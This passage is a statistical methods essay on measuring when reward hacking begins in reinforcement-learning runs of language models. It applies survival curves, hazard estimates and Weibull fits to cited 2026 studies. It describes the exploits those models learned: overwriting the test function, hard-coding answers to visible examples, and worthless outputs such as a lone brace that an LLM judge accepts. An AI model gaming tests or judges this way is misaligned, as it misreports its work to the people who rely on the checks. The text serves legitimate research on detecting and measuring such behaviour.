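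These intervals narrow slowly as runs are added. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026), a small first set of runs suggested that only some runs of one recipe would cross a threshold. The researchers set those runs aside and trained 20 new ones. Nine crossed, and the 95% interval for the true share was still 23% to 68%.

The median is no more certain. Its 95% interval contains every step at which the interval for S(t) includes 0.5. With the beta product limits, this range starts at step 110 and has no upper bound, because the upper limit for S(t) is still 0.72 at the horizon. An accurate report of the ten runs would therefore give the median as step 220, with an interval from 110 to beyond 400.

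Each of these intervals applies to a single step, so a shaded region made by joining them is too narrow for the curve as a whole. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* tested this with 1,000 simulated data sets of 200 subjects each, and in 61.2% of them the true curve left the region at some point. A claim about the entire curve requires a simultaneous band, which is wider. For a claim about one step, such as the share of runs still unhacked at step 300, the ordinary interval is enough if the researchers chose the step before seeing the data.

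### The right-hand end of the curve

No run trained past step 400, so the curve stops there. If the last observation is censored, Kaplan and Meier leave the estimate undefined after it, except that it must lie between zero and the last value. For the ten runs, the estimate after step 400 could be anything from 0 to 0.36. The beta product interval, which also allows for sampling error, becomes 0 to 0.72. In Kaplan and Meier's example, half of a sample die within a day and the other half are alive after 1,000 days. They write that the investigator should report 50% survival to day 1,000, not survival forever.

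Even within the horizon, the last part of the curve may rest on very few runs, so a flat tail can't establish that the remaining runs would never hack. The curve is flat at 0.36 from step 310 to step 400, but only three runs were at risk in that period. If each had a 25% chance of reaching onset in that period, all three would still be unhacked at step 400 42% of the time. The exact binomial interval for the chance of onset extends to 71%.

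More runs reduce the uncertainty, but 16 can still leave a lot of it. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) trained 16 copies of a small network for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, in each of three settings. In one setting, none of the 16 reached 50% accuracy on unseen examples. Their Kaplan-Meier curve would stay at 1.0 for all 40,000 epochs, but the exact confidence interval would include the possibility that about one run in five reaches that accuracy.

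### Waiting times in grokking and in optimizer exits

The 16 networks were part of a study of grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training examples and much later becomes accurate on new ones. Grokking experiments have the same censoring problem as reward hacking experiments, because some seeds don't make the transition before training ends. They also take little compute, so researchers can repeat them many times.

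Researchers often handle the problem by excluding runs. Song and Ye's *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) excluded 10 of 30 seeds, either because they did not grok within the budget or because a curve fitted them poorly, and estimated a contraction rate from the other 20. Among those 20, seeds with a higher rate had a shorter delay, so excluding the slowest seeds probably raised the average rate.

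In the second setting of the 16-copy experiment, 11 copies made the transition, at epoch 33,765 on average. Counting the other five at the 40,000-epoch budget gives a restricted mean of about 35,700 epochs. Reporting the restricted mean and the fraction that made the transition (11 of 16) would describe the setting much better than the average of the 11 alone.

Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, report all three figures. They compared a baseline network with one whose internal vectors they forced to have a fixed length, along with several other changes. The event was the first checkpoint with more than 95% accuracy on unseen examples, and in the main comparison every run continued to 50,000 epochs. With one-layer networks, these were the results:

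| Network | Runs that crossed | Mean of those runs | Restricted mean to 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 of 25 | 37,350 | 45,952 |
| Modified | 25 of 25 | 768 | 768 |

The means of the successful runs differ by 36,582 epochs, but this leaves out the 17 baseline runs that never crossed. The restricted means include those runs, counted as 50,000 epochs each, and differ by 45,184 epochs. Because of that cap, the difference in full waiting times is at least 45,184 epochs.

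Hampton and colleagues didn't stop runs at the first crossing, so they could also see later reversals. All 50 runs with two-layer networks crossed 95%, but 29 of them later fell back to 95% or below at one or more checkpoints. A Kaplan-Meier curve can't show such a reversal, because it counts only first crossings and never rises. If a model's hack rate passes 50% and later drops to 10%, its run still counts as hacked. A plot of the share of runs above the threshold at each step would show the recovery.

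The ratio of two restricted means can mislead. Haiyi Li (2026), in *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD*, measured how many updates an optimizer takes to move a network's parameters a fixed distance from a saved state. In one experiment on a small image classifier, which followed each path for 1,000 updates, the restricted mean was 107 updates with momentum intact. Li then repeatedly erased the optimizer's momentum, the running memory of past gradients that helps it keep moving in one direction. No path then covered the distance within the window, so the restricted mean was exactly 1,000, the length of the window.

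The ratio was 9.38, with a 95% interval from 8.67 to 10.10. Its numerator is the length of the window, so the ratio is not a precise measurement of the slowdown. A window of 2,000 updates would have roughly doubled the ratio if the paths had stayed inside. The narrow interval reflects only the variation among paths with normal momentum. Haiyi Li notes that the window limits this ratio.

The opposite mistake can occur when almost no paths exit in either group. In another experiment with the same kind of classifier, Haiyi Li compared two small learning rates and found a ratio of restricted mean exit times of 1.03, which passed a test of equality set in advance. But only 3% of paths had left the region at the larger rate and none at the smaller, so both restricted means were close to the length of the window, and the true exit times could still have differed greatly.

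Comparisons between reward hacking recipes have the same limits. If none of ten runs of a safer recipe hacks within 400 steps, its restricted mean is 400, which is 1.56 times the 256.6 for the recipe with six onsets. The maximum at this horizon is 400, so the result would be the same whether the safer recipe's runs would have started to hack at step 450 or never.

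## Estimating the hazard over training

The Kaplan-Meier curve for the ten runs drops by 0.12 at both step 220 and step 310, but the risk was higher at step 310. One of five unhacked runs reached onset at step 220, and one of four did at step 310. The hazard measures this risk among the runs that have not yet hacked. It can show whether a run that has gone 300 steps without hacking is at higher or lower risk than a new one.

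### The chance of onset at each step

If T is the onset step, the hazard at step t is

h(t) = P(T = t, given T ≥ t).

Because training moves in whole steps, the hazard at each step is a probability between 0 and 1. Rodríguez, in *Discrete Time Models*, contrasts this with the continuous-time hazard, which is a rate per unit of time and can exceed 1.

The hazard determines the survival function. Splitting survival into conditional probabilities, as for the Kaplan-Meier curve but at every step, gives

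S(t) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(t)].

The Kaplan-Meier estimate is this product with each h replaced by the number of onsets divided by the number of runs at risk. (Rodríguez defines S as the probability of reaching step t without an earlier event, so the product there stops one step sooner.)

Small hazards add up over a long run. If h is 0.0025 at every step, S(400) is 0.9975^400, or about 0.37, close to the 0.36 at the end of the curve for the ten runs.

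### Onset histograms and hack rates

A histogram of onset steps estimates the density f(t) = P(T = t), not the hazard. Because f(t) = h(t) × S(t − 1), the density for a given hazard shrinks as fewer runs remain unhacked. Suppose 1,000 runs have a constant hazard of 0.0025 per step. About 221 reach onset in the first 100 steps and about 105 between steps 300 and 400. The histogram falls by about half because only 472 runs were still unhacked at step 300, but the risk is unchanged, since about 22% of the runs unhacked at the start of each interval reach onset during it.

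Survival curves can also hide differences in the hazard. Panis, Schmidt and colleagues (2020) construct two conditions whose hazards cross twice while their survival curves never cross, in *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data*, a guide for psychologists who measure reaction times. Survival at any point depends on the hazard at every earlier point, so a late reversal in risk may only narrow the gap between two curves.

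The hack rate within a run is even easier to mistake for a hazard, because both are proportions that change over training. The hack rate is the share of rollouts that use exploits, while the hazard is the share of runs that reach onset at a given step, among those that have not yet hacked. At step 300, five of the ten runs have hacked, four have not, and one has been lost to the hardware fault. If the five use exploits in 90% of their rollouts and the four in none, the average hack rate across the nine runs is 50%, but the hazard at the next step may be well under 1%.

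The hazard and the hack rate can also have very different shapes. If the hack rate in every run climbed along the same smooth curve and crossed 50% at step 150, the hazard would be 0 through step 149 and 1 at step 150. Each run gives a full curve of hack rates but at most one onset. Deng and colleagues generated 100 curves for each recipe in the main test of their simulator, which would yield at most 100 onsets per recipe for estimating a hazard.

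### The Nelson-Aalen estimate

Estimating h separately at each step gives unusable results. For the ten runs, the estimate is zero at 395 of the 400 steps and between 0.10 and 0.25 at the other five. *History of applications of martingales in survival analysis* (2010) notes that the hazard is hard to estimate as an arbitrary function of time, but its running total is easy to estimate. Wayne Nelson proposed estimating the running total in 1969 as a graphical tool for engineers studying equipment failures, and Odd Aalen developed the method independently in a 1972 master's thesis.

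The estimated cumulative hazard adds up the onsets at each step divided by the number at risk:

A(t) = Σ d_i / n_i.

| Onset step | Onsets / at risk | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1/10 | 0.100 |
| 110 | 1/9 | 0.211 |
| 150 | 2/8 | 0.461 |
| 220 | 1/5 | 0.661 |
| 310 | 1/4 | 0.911 |

On average, n runs at risk with hazard h produce n × h onsets, so the number of onsets divided by n equals h plus an error that averages zero. *From Risk Sets to Martingales* (2022) sets out this reasoning formally. Like the Kaplan-Meier curve, this estimate requires that runs lost early had the same risk as those that continued.

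Clark and colleagues suggest reading the cumulative hazard as the number of events expected per subject if the event could happen repeatedly. On this reading, a cumulative hazard of 0.911 at step 310 means that a run would have about 0.9 onsets by that step on average if researchers could restore it to its unhacked state after every onset without changing its risk. It is not the probability that a run has begun hacking by then.

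In continuous time S = exp(−A), so the Nelson-Aalen estimate of 0.911 gives a survival probability of 0.40, while the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 0.36. Lindqvist (2021), in *STK4080 Slides4 2021*, attributes the gap to the approximation −log(1 − x) ≈ x, which is accurate only for small x. The last onset occurs with four runs at risk, so it adds 0.25 to the Nelson-Aalen estimate but 0.288 to −log S. The two methods agree closely when many runs are at risk.

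The slope of the cumulative curve shows the hazard. The curve is straight when the hazard is constant, steepens when it rises and flattens when it falls. For the ten runs, the curve climbs by 0.10 in the first 100 steps, 0.36 in the next 100 and 0.45 in the last 200. The average slope per 1,000 steps therefore rises from 1.0 to 3.6 and then falls to 2.3, so the hazard seems to peak between steps 100 and 200.

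Such an impression needs a confidence interval, but *Large Deviations of the Estimated Cumulative Hazard Rate* (2019) warns that the usual intervals rely on large-sample theory and cannot be trusted with small samples. One alternative is to take −log of the beta product limits for S at step 310, which were 0.08 and 0.72. This gives a range of 0.33 to 2.5 for the cumulative hazard, so even its total height is uncertain by a factor of more than seven.

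### Onsets per run-step

A simpler estimate divides the number of onsets by the exposure, the total number of steps that runs trained while still at risk. The six hacked runs contributed 1,020 run-steps before onset, the run with the hardware fault contributed 200, and the other three contributed 1,200 in total. Six onsets in 2,420 run-steps is a rate of 0.0025 per step.

The same calculation works within a period. In the first 100 steps, one run contributed 80 run-steps and nine contributed 100 each, totaling 980. Between steps 100 and 200, the runs with onsets at 110, 150 and 150 contributed 10, 50 and 50, and the six that reached step 200 without hacking contributed 600 in total. After step 200, the last two runs that hacked contributed 20 and 110, and the three that never hacked contributed 600 in total.

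| Steps | Onsets | Run-steps | Onsets per 1,000 run-steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 1 | 980 | 1.0 | 0.03–5.7 |
| 100–200 | 3 | 710 | 4.2 | 0.9–12.3 |
| 200–400 | 2 | 730 | 2.7 | 0.3–9.9 |
| All | 6 | 2,420 | 2.5 | 0.9–5.4 |

The middle run-step rate is higher than the slope of 3.6 because it divides onsets by the average number of runs at risk over the whole period, which was only 7.1. The Nelson-Aalen estimate, which gives the slope, divides each onset by the number at risk at that step, which was nine and then eight.

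The intervals are calculated by treating the number of onsets as a Poisson count, the standard model for rare events. The mean of the count is the hazard times the exposure. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives exact 95% limits of 0.62 and 8.77 for a count of three. Dividing these by 710 run-steps gives 0.9 to 12.3 onsets per 1,000 run-steps. The limits are exact only if the exposure is fixed. In training runs, the exposure depends partly on when onsets occur, so the intervals are approximate.

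The intervals for all three narrower periods contain the overall rate of 2.5, but this is a weak check. If six onsets fell at random among the 2,420 run-steps, at least three would land between steps 100 and 200 about 24% of the time. The estimated hazard in that period is 4.1 times the hazard in the previous period, but the exact interval for this ratio runs from 0.33 to more than 200.

The apparent rise and fall is compatible with both a constant hazard and one that quadrupled after step 100, and ten runs are too few to distinguish them. Even if the hazard is constant, its interval of 0.9 to 5.4 per 1,000 steps puts the median onset anywhere from about step 130 to step 760.

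### Choosing the periods

A piecewise exponential model divides training into periods and assumes a constant hazard within each. Rodríguez, in *The Piece-Wise Exponential Model*, recommends short periods where the hazard changes quickly and long ones where it changes slowly. With few onsets this advice is hard to follow, because nobody knows in advance where the hazard changes, and a short period may contain no onsets. *Intensity-Based Estimation of Extreme Value Models for Highly Censored Data* (2026) adds that if the true hazard varies within a period, the estimate does not give the hazard at any particular moment in it. The figure of 4.2 is therefore a rate for steps 100 to 200 as a whole and should not be plotted as the hazard at step 150.

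The choice of boundaries can create or remove a trend. With one boundary at step 200, the ten runs have 4 onsets in 1,690 run-steps and then 2 in 730, so the hazard appears to rise slightly, from 2.4 to 2.7 per 1,000 run-steps. With the boundary at step 160, they have 4 onsets in 1,450 run-steps and then 2 in 970, so the hazard appears to fall from 2.8 to 2.1. Researchers should therefore choose the boundaries before they see the onsets.

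A rough piecewise hazard may be good enough for estimating survival. Rodríguez approximates a smoothly falling hazard with four constant pieces. The two hazards give indistinguishable survival curves, though the pieces follow only the broad outline of the smooth hazard. But this also means a good fit to the survival curve is poor evidence that a model has the right hazard.

### Smoothing the jumps

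Kernel smoothing avoids fixed boundaries. It spreads each jump in the Nelson-Aalen estimate over nearby steps, on the assumption that the hazard changes gradually. The formula in *Advanced Online Survival Analysis Tool for Predictive Modelling in Clinical Data Science* is

h(t) = (1/b) × Σ K((t − t_i)/b) × (jump at t_i),

where b is the bandwidth and K(x) = 0.75(1 − x²) for x between −1 and 1. An onset at step t itself gets the most weight, and one more than b steps away gets none.

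At step 150 with a bandwidth of 100, the onsets at steps 80, 110, 150 and 220 all contribute to the estimate. Their weighted jumps are 0.038, 0.070, 0.188 and 0.077, which add up to 0.372. Dividing by 100 gives a hazard of 3.7 per 1,000 steps.

The estimate depends heavily on the bandwidth. At step 265, midway between the last two onsets, a bandwidth of 100 gives a hazard of 2.7 per 1,000, while a bandwidth of 40 gives zero because no onset is within 40 steps. *Confidence Bands for Hazard Rate* (2005) describes choosing the smoothing parameter as the main challenge for this type of estimate. Within one bandwidth of step 0 or the horizon, part of the window also has no data, so software has to use asymmetric kernels.

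Panis and colleagues say that seeing the shape of a continuous hazard takes at least 1,000 trials for one person in one condition. Collecting that much data is feasible for button presses but not for most training runs. They recommend wide time bins instead, which give a more stable estimate but less detail about timing. If six of ten runs begin reward hacking, a smoothed curve mostly shows when those six onsets happened to occur.

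### Regression on run-steps

Discrete-time regression treats each step of each unhacked run as one row of data, with an outcome of 1 if onset occurred at that step and 0 otherwise. The ten runs give 2,420 rows, six of which have a 1. An ordinary logistic regression can then estimate the hazard:

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α_t + βx,

where α_t sets the baseline at step t and x is some feature of the recipe, such as its learning rate.

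Six onsets are too few to estimate 400 separate values of α_t, so the analyst has to restrict them. Using three values, one for each period in the table, reproduces the rates 1/980, 3/710 and 2/730. Replacing α_t with a + c log t assumes a smooth trend, which rises if c is positive and falls if it is negative. Rodríguez explains that the likelihood has the same form as it would for independent rows, but the rows of one run are not independent outcomes, and the precision of the estimates depends mainly on the number of onsets, not the number of rows.

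The logistic form assumes that a change in x multiplies the odds of onset by the same factor at every step. The complementary log-log form instead uses log[−log(1 − h)] on the left-hand side and assumes that a change in x multiplies an underlying continuous hazard. The two are almost identical at a hazard of 0.0025 per step, but they differ over longer blocks. If onset has a 22% chance in a block of 100 steps, doubling the odds raises it to 36%, whereas doubling the underlying hazard raises it to 39%.

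The complementary log-log model is the more natural choice for runs evaluated only at checkpoints. Each row covers the gap between two checkpoints, and the hazard need not be constant within the gap. But a run that ends between checkpoints counts only up to the last one it reached, so its exposure after that checkpoint goes unused. With checkpoints every 150 steps, the run with the hardware fault at step 200 would count only to step 150.

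### The Weibull model

The methods so far leave the shape of the hazard fairly open. The Weibull model assumes a shape with just two parameters:

h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k − 1).

The scale λ is the step by which 63% of runs have hacked. As *A maximum-mean-discrepancy goodness-of-fit test for censored data* (2018) describes, the hazard falls over time when the shape k is below 1, stays constant when k is 1, and rises when k is above 1. For example, the hazard at step 400 is twice the hazard at step 100 when k = 1.5, and half when k = 0.5.

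A Weibull model cannot represent a hazard that rises and then falls, which is the pattern in the table of run-step rates. Fitted to such data, it would capture only the overall trend. Panis and colleagues show that a log-normal distribution can have a hazard with such a peak.

Fitting the ten runs by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the data most probable, gives k = 1.49 and λ = 361. If these estimates are right, the hazard doubles between steps 100 and 400. But a likelihood-ratio test against a constant hazard (k = 1) gives a p-value of about 0.29, so runs with a constant hazard would often show at least this much apparent change in hazard.

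Makalic and Schmidt (2022), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of the Weibull distribution with reduced bias*, also show that the standard estimate of k is too high on average, by a fraction of about 1.38/n for n complete observations. In their simulations with ten observations and a true k of 1, the average estimate was 1.17. In small experiments, the hazard therefore tends to appear to be rising when it is not. The error grows with censoring. Their correction for runs that share a fixed horizon lowers the estimate for the ten runs from 1.49 to about 1.1, though this is approximate because one of the runs ended early.

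### How many onsets reveal a shape

Makalic and Schmidt also give the large-sample variance of the estimate of k from complete data, 6k²/(nπ²). Dividing by k² and taking the square root gives the standard error of log k:

√6 / (π√n) = 0.78 / √n.

With six onsets, the standard error is 0.32 on the log scale, so a 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by 1.87 to the estimate times 1.87, since exp(1.96 × 0.32) is 1.87. An estimate of exactly 1 would have an interval from 0.53 to 1.87, which includes both clearly falling and clearly rising hazards.

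To separate k = 1 from k = 1.5 with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, log 1.5 must be 2.80 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the test and 0.84 for the power). Since log 1.5 is 0.405, the standard error can be at most 0.145, and

n = (0.78 / 0.145)² ≈ 29.

About 30 runs would therefore be enough if every run hacked. Larger departures from a constant hazard take fewer onsets to detect. The same formula gives about ten onsets for k = 2, although the approximation is rough with so few, and more than 140 for k = 1.2.

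Censoring raises these numbers. The estimate of k depends on how widely onsets are spread, and a horizon hides the latest ones, so each observed onset gives less information about the shape. The variance formula that Makalic and Schmidt give for a fixed horizon leads to these requirements for separating k = 1 from k = 1.5:

| Share of runs that hack by the horizon | Standard error of log k | Onsets needed | Runs needed |
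|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.78 / √onsets | 29 | 29 |
| 64% | 0.90 / √onsets | 39 | 60 |
| 30% | 0.96 / √onsets | 44 | 146 |

The Kaplan-Meier estimate for the ten runs implies that 64% hack by step 400. At that level of censoring, six onsets leave k uncertain by a factor of 2.05 either way, slightly worse than the complete-data formula suggests. Censoring has a larger effect on the number of runs needed. A recipe like this one would need about 60 runs to reach the same power, and a safer recipe would need far more because most of its runs would produce no onset. Extending the horizon can help by adding onsets and by revealing the late ones.

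Pooling recipes is another way to collect enough onsets. The main evaluation by Deng and colleagues used ten runs for each of eight recipes, and if 64% of those 80 runs hacked, there would be about 51 onsets. The analysis would need a separate λ for each recipe and would have to assume that all eight share one k. Adding more recipes would not remove the upward bias, because each one adds another λ to estimate from only ten runs.

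## Onset steps measured in repeated runs

Few researchers repeat a recipe often enough to show a distribution of onset steps, partly because repeated runs take so much computing time. The largest published collection appears to be Deng and colleagues' 325 runs of 33 recipes, which total 75,399 training steps and more than 19 million rollouts. Their runs took an average of about 49 hours of GPU time with Qwen3-4B and about 13 with Qwen3-0.6B. Distinguishing a constant hazard from a Weibull shape of 1.5 would require about 60 runs of one recipe, or almost 3,000 hours of GPU time with the 4B model.

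### Ten runs per recipe

Most of the collection (305 runs) uses the overwritten test function. The other 20 runs use a loophole that lets code earn the full reward by passing only the examples printed in the prompt, so a model can hard-code the expected outputs. Deng and colleagues count such an answer as a hack only if it passes every printed example and fails all the other tests. They ran each model size ten times with this loophole, for up to 400 steps per run. The ten 0.6B runs total 3,602 steps instead of 4,000, so at least one of them probably ended early.

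In this collection, onset is the step at which the hack rate reaches 50%, and runs that never reach it are assigned the training horizon as their onset step. Deng and colleagues tested how well the median onset of five runs predicts that of another five, using eight Qwen3-4B recipes that all use the overwritten test function. They randomly split each recipe's ten runs in half, compared the two medians, and repeated this 100 times. The medians differed by 23.5% on average.

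| Recipe | Difference in median onset | Difference in 20th percentile (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, low learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Easiest problems first | 9% | 5% |
| Random order A | 17% | 23% |
| Random order, 64 rollouts per prompt | 22% | 7% |
| Most hackable problems first | 27% | 13% |
| Random order B | 28% | 21% |
| Random order, 32 rollouts per prompt | 40% | 8% |
| Least hackable problems first | 45% | 55% |

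The last column converts the loss that Deng and colleagues report for the 20th percentile into an average difference. Their loss multiplies overestimates by 0.8 and underestimates by 0.2. Random splits produce both about equally often, so the average difference is roughly twice the loss.

The 23.5% figure overstates the error of a five-run median, because the median of the five held-out runs is just as uncertain. The difference between two independent errors of the same typical size is about √2 times as large as either one, so a single five-run median is typically about 17% away from the recipe's true median.

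These differences also roughly indicate how much single runs vary. If onset steps were normally distributed, the 9% difference for the easiest-first recipe would correspond to a standard deviation of about 15% of the median onset. The nonzero differences, found in seven recipes, average 27%, which would correspond to a standard deviation of about 40%. With a median onset at step 100, about a third of runs would then begin hacking before step 60 or after step 140.

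A normal distribution probably describes the onset steps of some recipes poorly. With 32 rollouts per prompt, the medians of the two halves differ by 40%, but their 20th percentiles differ by only 8%. One half always contains at least three of the five earliest onsets, so its median is no later than the fifth onset, and the other half's median is no earlier than the sixth. A wide gap between the fifth and sixth onsets therefore separates the medians however the runs are split. The figures would fit a recipe in which about half of the runs began hacking at similar steps and the rest began much later or never did.

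Five runs per recipe also don't rank recipes very reliably. When each recipe's runs were split into halves, the two rankings of the eight recipes by median onset step had an average correlation of only 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

### A recipe with no measured spread

The recipe in the first row of the table differs from the standard one in having less than half the learning rate. Its error is exactly zero for both the median and the 20th percentile. For the halves to agree exactly in all 100 splits, practically all ten runs must have the same recorded onset. Ten runs with different seeds are extremely unlikely to all cross 50% at the same step.

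More plausibly, none of the ten runs reached 50%, and Deng and colleagues recorded the same horizon as the onset step for each. Their simulator, which predicts onset steps for untried recipes, also has zero error here, which is consistent with this explanation because simulated runs that never cross the threshold receive the same horizon. This is an inference, since the published table gives errors, not individual onset steps.

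If the inference is right, the zeros come from ten right-censored runs and do not show that this recipe has a predictable onset. The exact 95% interval for the share of its runs that would hack by the horizon is 0% to 31%. Leaving the recipe out raises the average difference between five-run medians from 23.5% to 26.9%. Capping may also reduce the apparent spread of other recipes, because it gives the same onset to every run that would have crossed the threshold after the horizon. Deng and colleagues plan to release their step-by-step records, which would let other researchers mark these runs as censored and estimate survival curves.

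### Hard and easy programming problems

Wong and colleagues also varied problem difficulty in their ten-run, 400-step experiments. Before training, the model solved about 20% of the hard set and 49% of the easy set. With no monitor penalizing exploits, all ten runs on the hard set began hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set. The exact 95% confidence intervals for the share of runs that began hacking are 69% to 100% on the hard set and 26% to 88% on the easy set.

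These shares alone are not conclusive, because even if difficulty made no difference, four unhacked runs out of 20 would all fall in the same group of ten about 9% of the time. The onset steps are stronger evidence, since Wong and colleagues found that hacking began an average of 70 steps later on the easy set (p < 0.001).

The paper does not explain how this average treats runs that never hacked, or whether it includes the monitored runs plotted beside the unmonitored ones. Four of the unmonitored easy runs never hacked. If the average counted each of them as 400, they would contribute 160 steps to the easy-set average. The six easy runs that hacked would then have to start earlier than the hard ones, unless the hard-set runs had an average onset of step 225 or later. An average that includes only hacked runs needs no such condition, so it seems the more natural reading.

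On that reading, the 70-step difference understates the delay because it omits the four runs that went longest without hacking. For example, if the average onset were step 100 on the hard set and step 170 among the six easy-set runs that hacked, the restricted mean to step 400 would be 100 on the hard set and 0.6 × 170 + 0.4 × 400 = 262 on the easy set, a difference of 162 steps.

The onset rule has the opposite effect, because it requires exploits to outnumber correct answers, which are more common on the easy set. If the share of correct answers stayed at its starting level until exploits overtook it, exploits would need to pass 20% of rollouts on the hard set and 49% on the easy set. Some of the 70 steps may therefore be the time exploits took to grow from the lower level to the higher one. A fixed threshold for both sets, such as 50%, would remove the difference in levels.

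### Another 400 steps

Wong and colleagues continued all ten easy-set runs to step 800 to check whether the four unhacked runs had needed more time. The hack rate on test problems barely changed in any run, and the average stayed the same, so apparently none of the four began hacking in the second 400 steps.

This result would be fairly unlikely under a constant hazard. If 60% of runs start hacking in the first 400 steps, a run that hasn't started hacking by step 400 would also have a 60% chance of starting by step 800. The probability that all four remaining runs reach step 800 without hacking would be 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. But 60% is a rough estimate from ten runs. If the true share were 40%, the probability would be 0.6⁴, or 13%.

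The extension added 1,600 run-steps without an onset, which gives an upper 95% limit of 2.3 onsets per 1,000 run-steps for that period. If hacking began at step 170 on average in the six hacked runs, as in the illustration, the estimated rate in the first 400 steps was also 2.3 per 1,000. The results therefore suggest that the hazard fell after step 400, but they are compatible with a hazard that stayed close to the earlier estimate.

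A fall might also come from the learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the model. Wong and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve. In a 400-step cosine schedule, the rate is about 15% of its peak at step 300 and close to zero at step 400. Wong and colleagues do not give the learning rate of the extension. If it stayed very low, the model could hardly have learned a new exploit, however many steps it trained. If it went back up, the absence of new onsets is more informative about the four runs.

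The measurement at step 800 also differs from the onset rule. In training, the prompt always calls the test function run_tests(), but on test problems Wong and colleagues pick one of eleven other names at random. If a model learned late in training to write a function called run_tests regardless of the name in the prompt, it would hack in training but appear not to hack on the test problems. Hack rates from the training rollouts between steps 400 and 800 would show whether this happened.

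### A published hazard ratio

Survival analyses of reward hacking are very rare, and the only published hazard estimate appears to come from *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026). The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using a second language model to judge its answers. Some judge models accept worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The trained model rarely gives such answers by itself, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on a set of its own correct solutions in which some had been replaced with 14 kinds of worthless answer.

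Every ten steps, Lyu and colleagues measured how often each exploit produced a wrong answer that the judge accepted. An exploit reached onset when this rate was at least five percentage points above its step 0 value at two evaluations in a row. Twelve of the 36 main runs had an onset within 300 steps, all of them among the 21 runs that combined planted exploits with hard problems. Of the other 15 runs, 12 combined planted exploits with easy problems and three had no planted exploits.

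Lyu and colleagues fitted a Cox model, a standard regression for survival data that estimates how a feature multiplies the hazard without estimating the hazard itself. The feature was the expected number of accepted exploits in one batch at the start of training. The hazard ratio was 10.5 per unit of the natural logarithm of this number (95% interval 5.1 to 58.8), so doubling the number multiplies the hazard by about five (95% interval about 3 to 17).

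Each run contains 14 possible exploits, and the first to spread tends to crowd out the rest, so Lyu and colleagues censored the others when the first reached onset. The resulting hazard is the risk that a particular exploit reaches onset at a given step if none has done so yet. It does not predict what would happen to the second exploit if researchers blocked the first.

The Cox model does not show whether the hazard rises or falls over training, because it compares different exploits at the same step. Lyu and colleagues also plot the share of runs with an onset by each step. All runs had the same 300-step horizon, so subtracting this share from one gives the Kaplan-Meier curve. But the 21 hard-problem runs combine seven judges with three fine-tuned starting models, so each run uses a different recipe. Their onset steps therefore vary partly because of the recipe and partly by chance. No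 published study seems to have estimated how the hazard of reward hacking changes over training within a single recipe.

### A survival curve from six real runs

Six later runs by Lyu and colleagues come closer to repetition, and the published results include the onset step of each. They planted only two exploits, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and tried three combinations of judge and exploits with two seeds each. Runs with different seeds also started from different fine-tuned models, so even these pairs are not strict repetitions.

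| Judge and planted exploits | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B; false claims of authority and of proof | 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B; an opening brace and "Thought process:" | 40 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B; false claims of proof and fake system messages | 60 | 50 |

The two seeds never differ by more than ten steps, which is the gap between evaluations. All six runs reached onset, so the Kaplan-Meier estimate is simply the share of runs still unhacked:

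| Step | Runs at risk | Onsets | S(t) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.22–0.96 |
| 50 | 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.04–0.78 |
| 60 | 2 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.46 |

No run had an onset in the first 30 steps. In the next three ten-step periods, onset occurred in 33%, 50% and 100% of the runs still at risk. With a constant hazard and the same total of 300 run-steps, all six onsets would come after step 30 only about 1% of the time. A Weibull fit gives a shape k of about 7, with an approximate 95% interval from 4 to 13. Correcting for the upward bias in small samples would still leave k well above 1. Six runs can therefore be enough to detect a rising hazard if their onsets are close enough together.

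Combining three recipes, if anything, makes the result more convincing, because differences between recipes normally widen the spread of onsets and make the pooled hazard look flatter. But the result applies to runs in which the exploit was common from the start. Before training, the first exploit to spread made up between 1.4% and 2.6% of answers, so a batch of 256 already contained about four to seven examples, and there was practically no wait for the first one. In the coding experiments of Wong and colleagues, nobody planted the exploit in advance, so chance can have a larger effect on when it first appears.

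The five-point threshold also marks an early stage of hacking. It is much lower than the 50% threshold Deng and colleagues used, so the onset steps from the two experiments are not directly comparable.

### Runs with an outcome but no onset step

Some studies repeat runs but report only how they ended. *Hacktrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting reward hacking in code, gives the final state of ten runs of one setting. Seven ended in hacking, and their final models passed 90% to 100% of the visible tests but only 1.7% of the complete ones. Two runs collapsed and passed no tests. The last run counts as honest, but it passed only 8% of the visible tests and none of the complete ones, so it had hardly learned the task.

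These results give one point on a cumulative incidence curve, 70% by the end of training, but not the curve's shape. Collapse was much less common in the experiments of Wong and colleagues, where the model degenerated in 12 of 670 runs. All 12 used either a monitor or a reward for partly correct code. So the importance of collapse as a competing event depends heavily on the training setup.

With only two runs per recipe, even the share of runs that eventually hack is very uncertain. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models on about 70,000 artificial documents that described the exploits, then ran reinforcement learning with two seeds per model. Both Olmo models learned to hack in both runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did in either run. Each model's two seeds gave the same result, which suggests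 that the choice of model matters. However, the exact 95% interval for the share of runs that hack is 16% to 100% for each Olmo model and 0% to 84% for each GPT-OSS model.

In several long runs, Golechha and colleagues also saw the model learn to hack and then lose the exploit, with the reward falling to nearly zero. With further training, the model learned to hack again, more robustly. A survival curve would record only the first of these two onsets.

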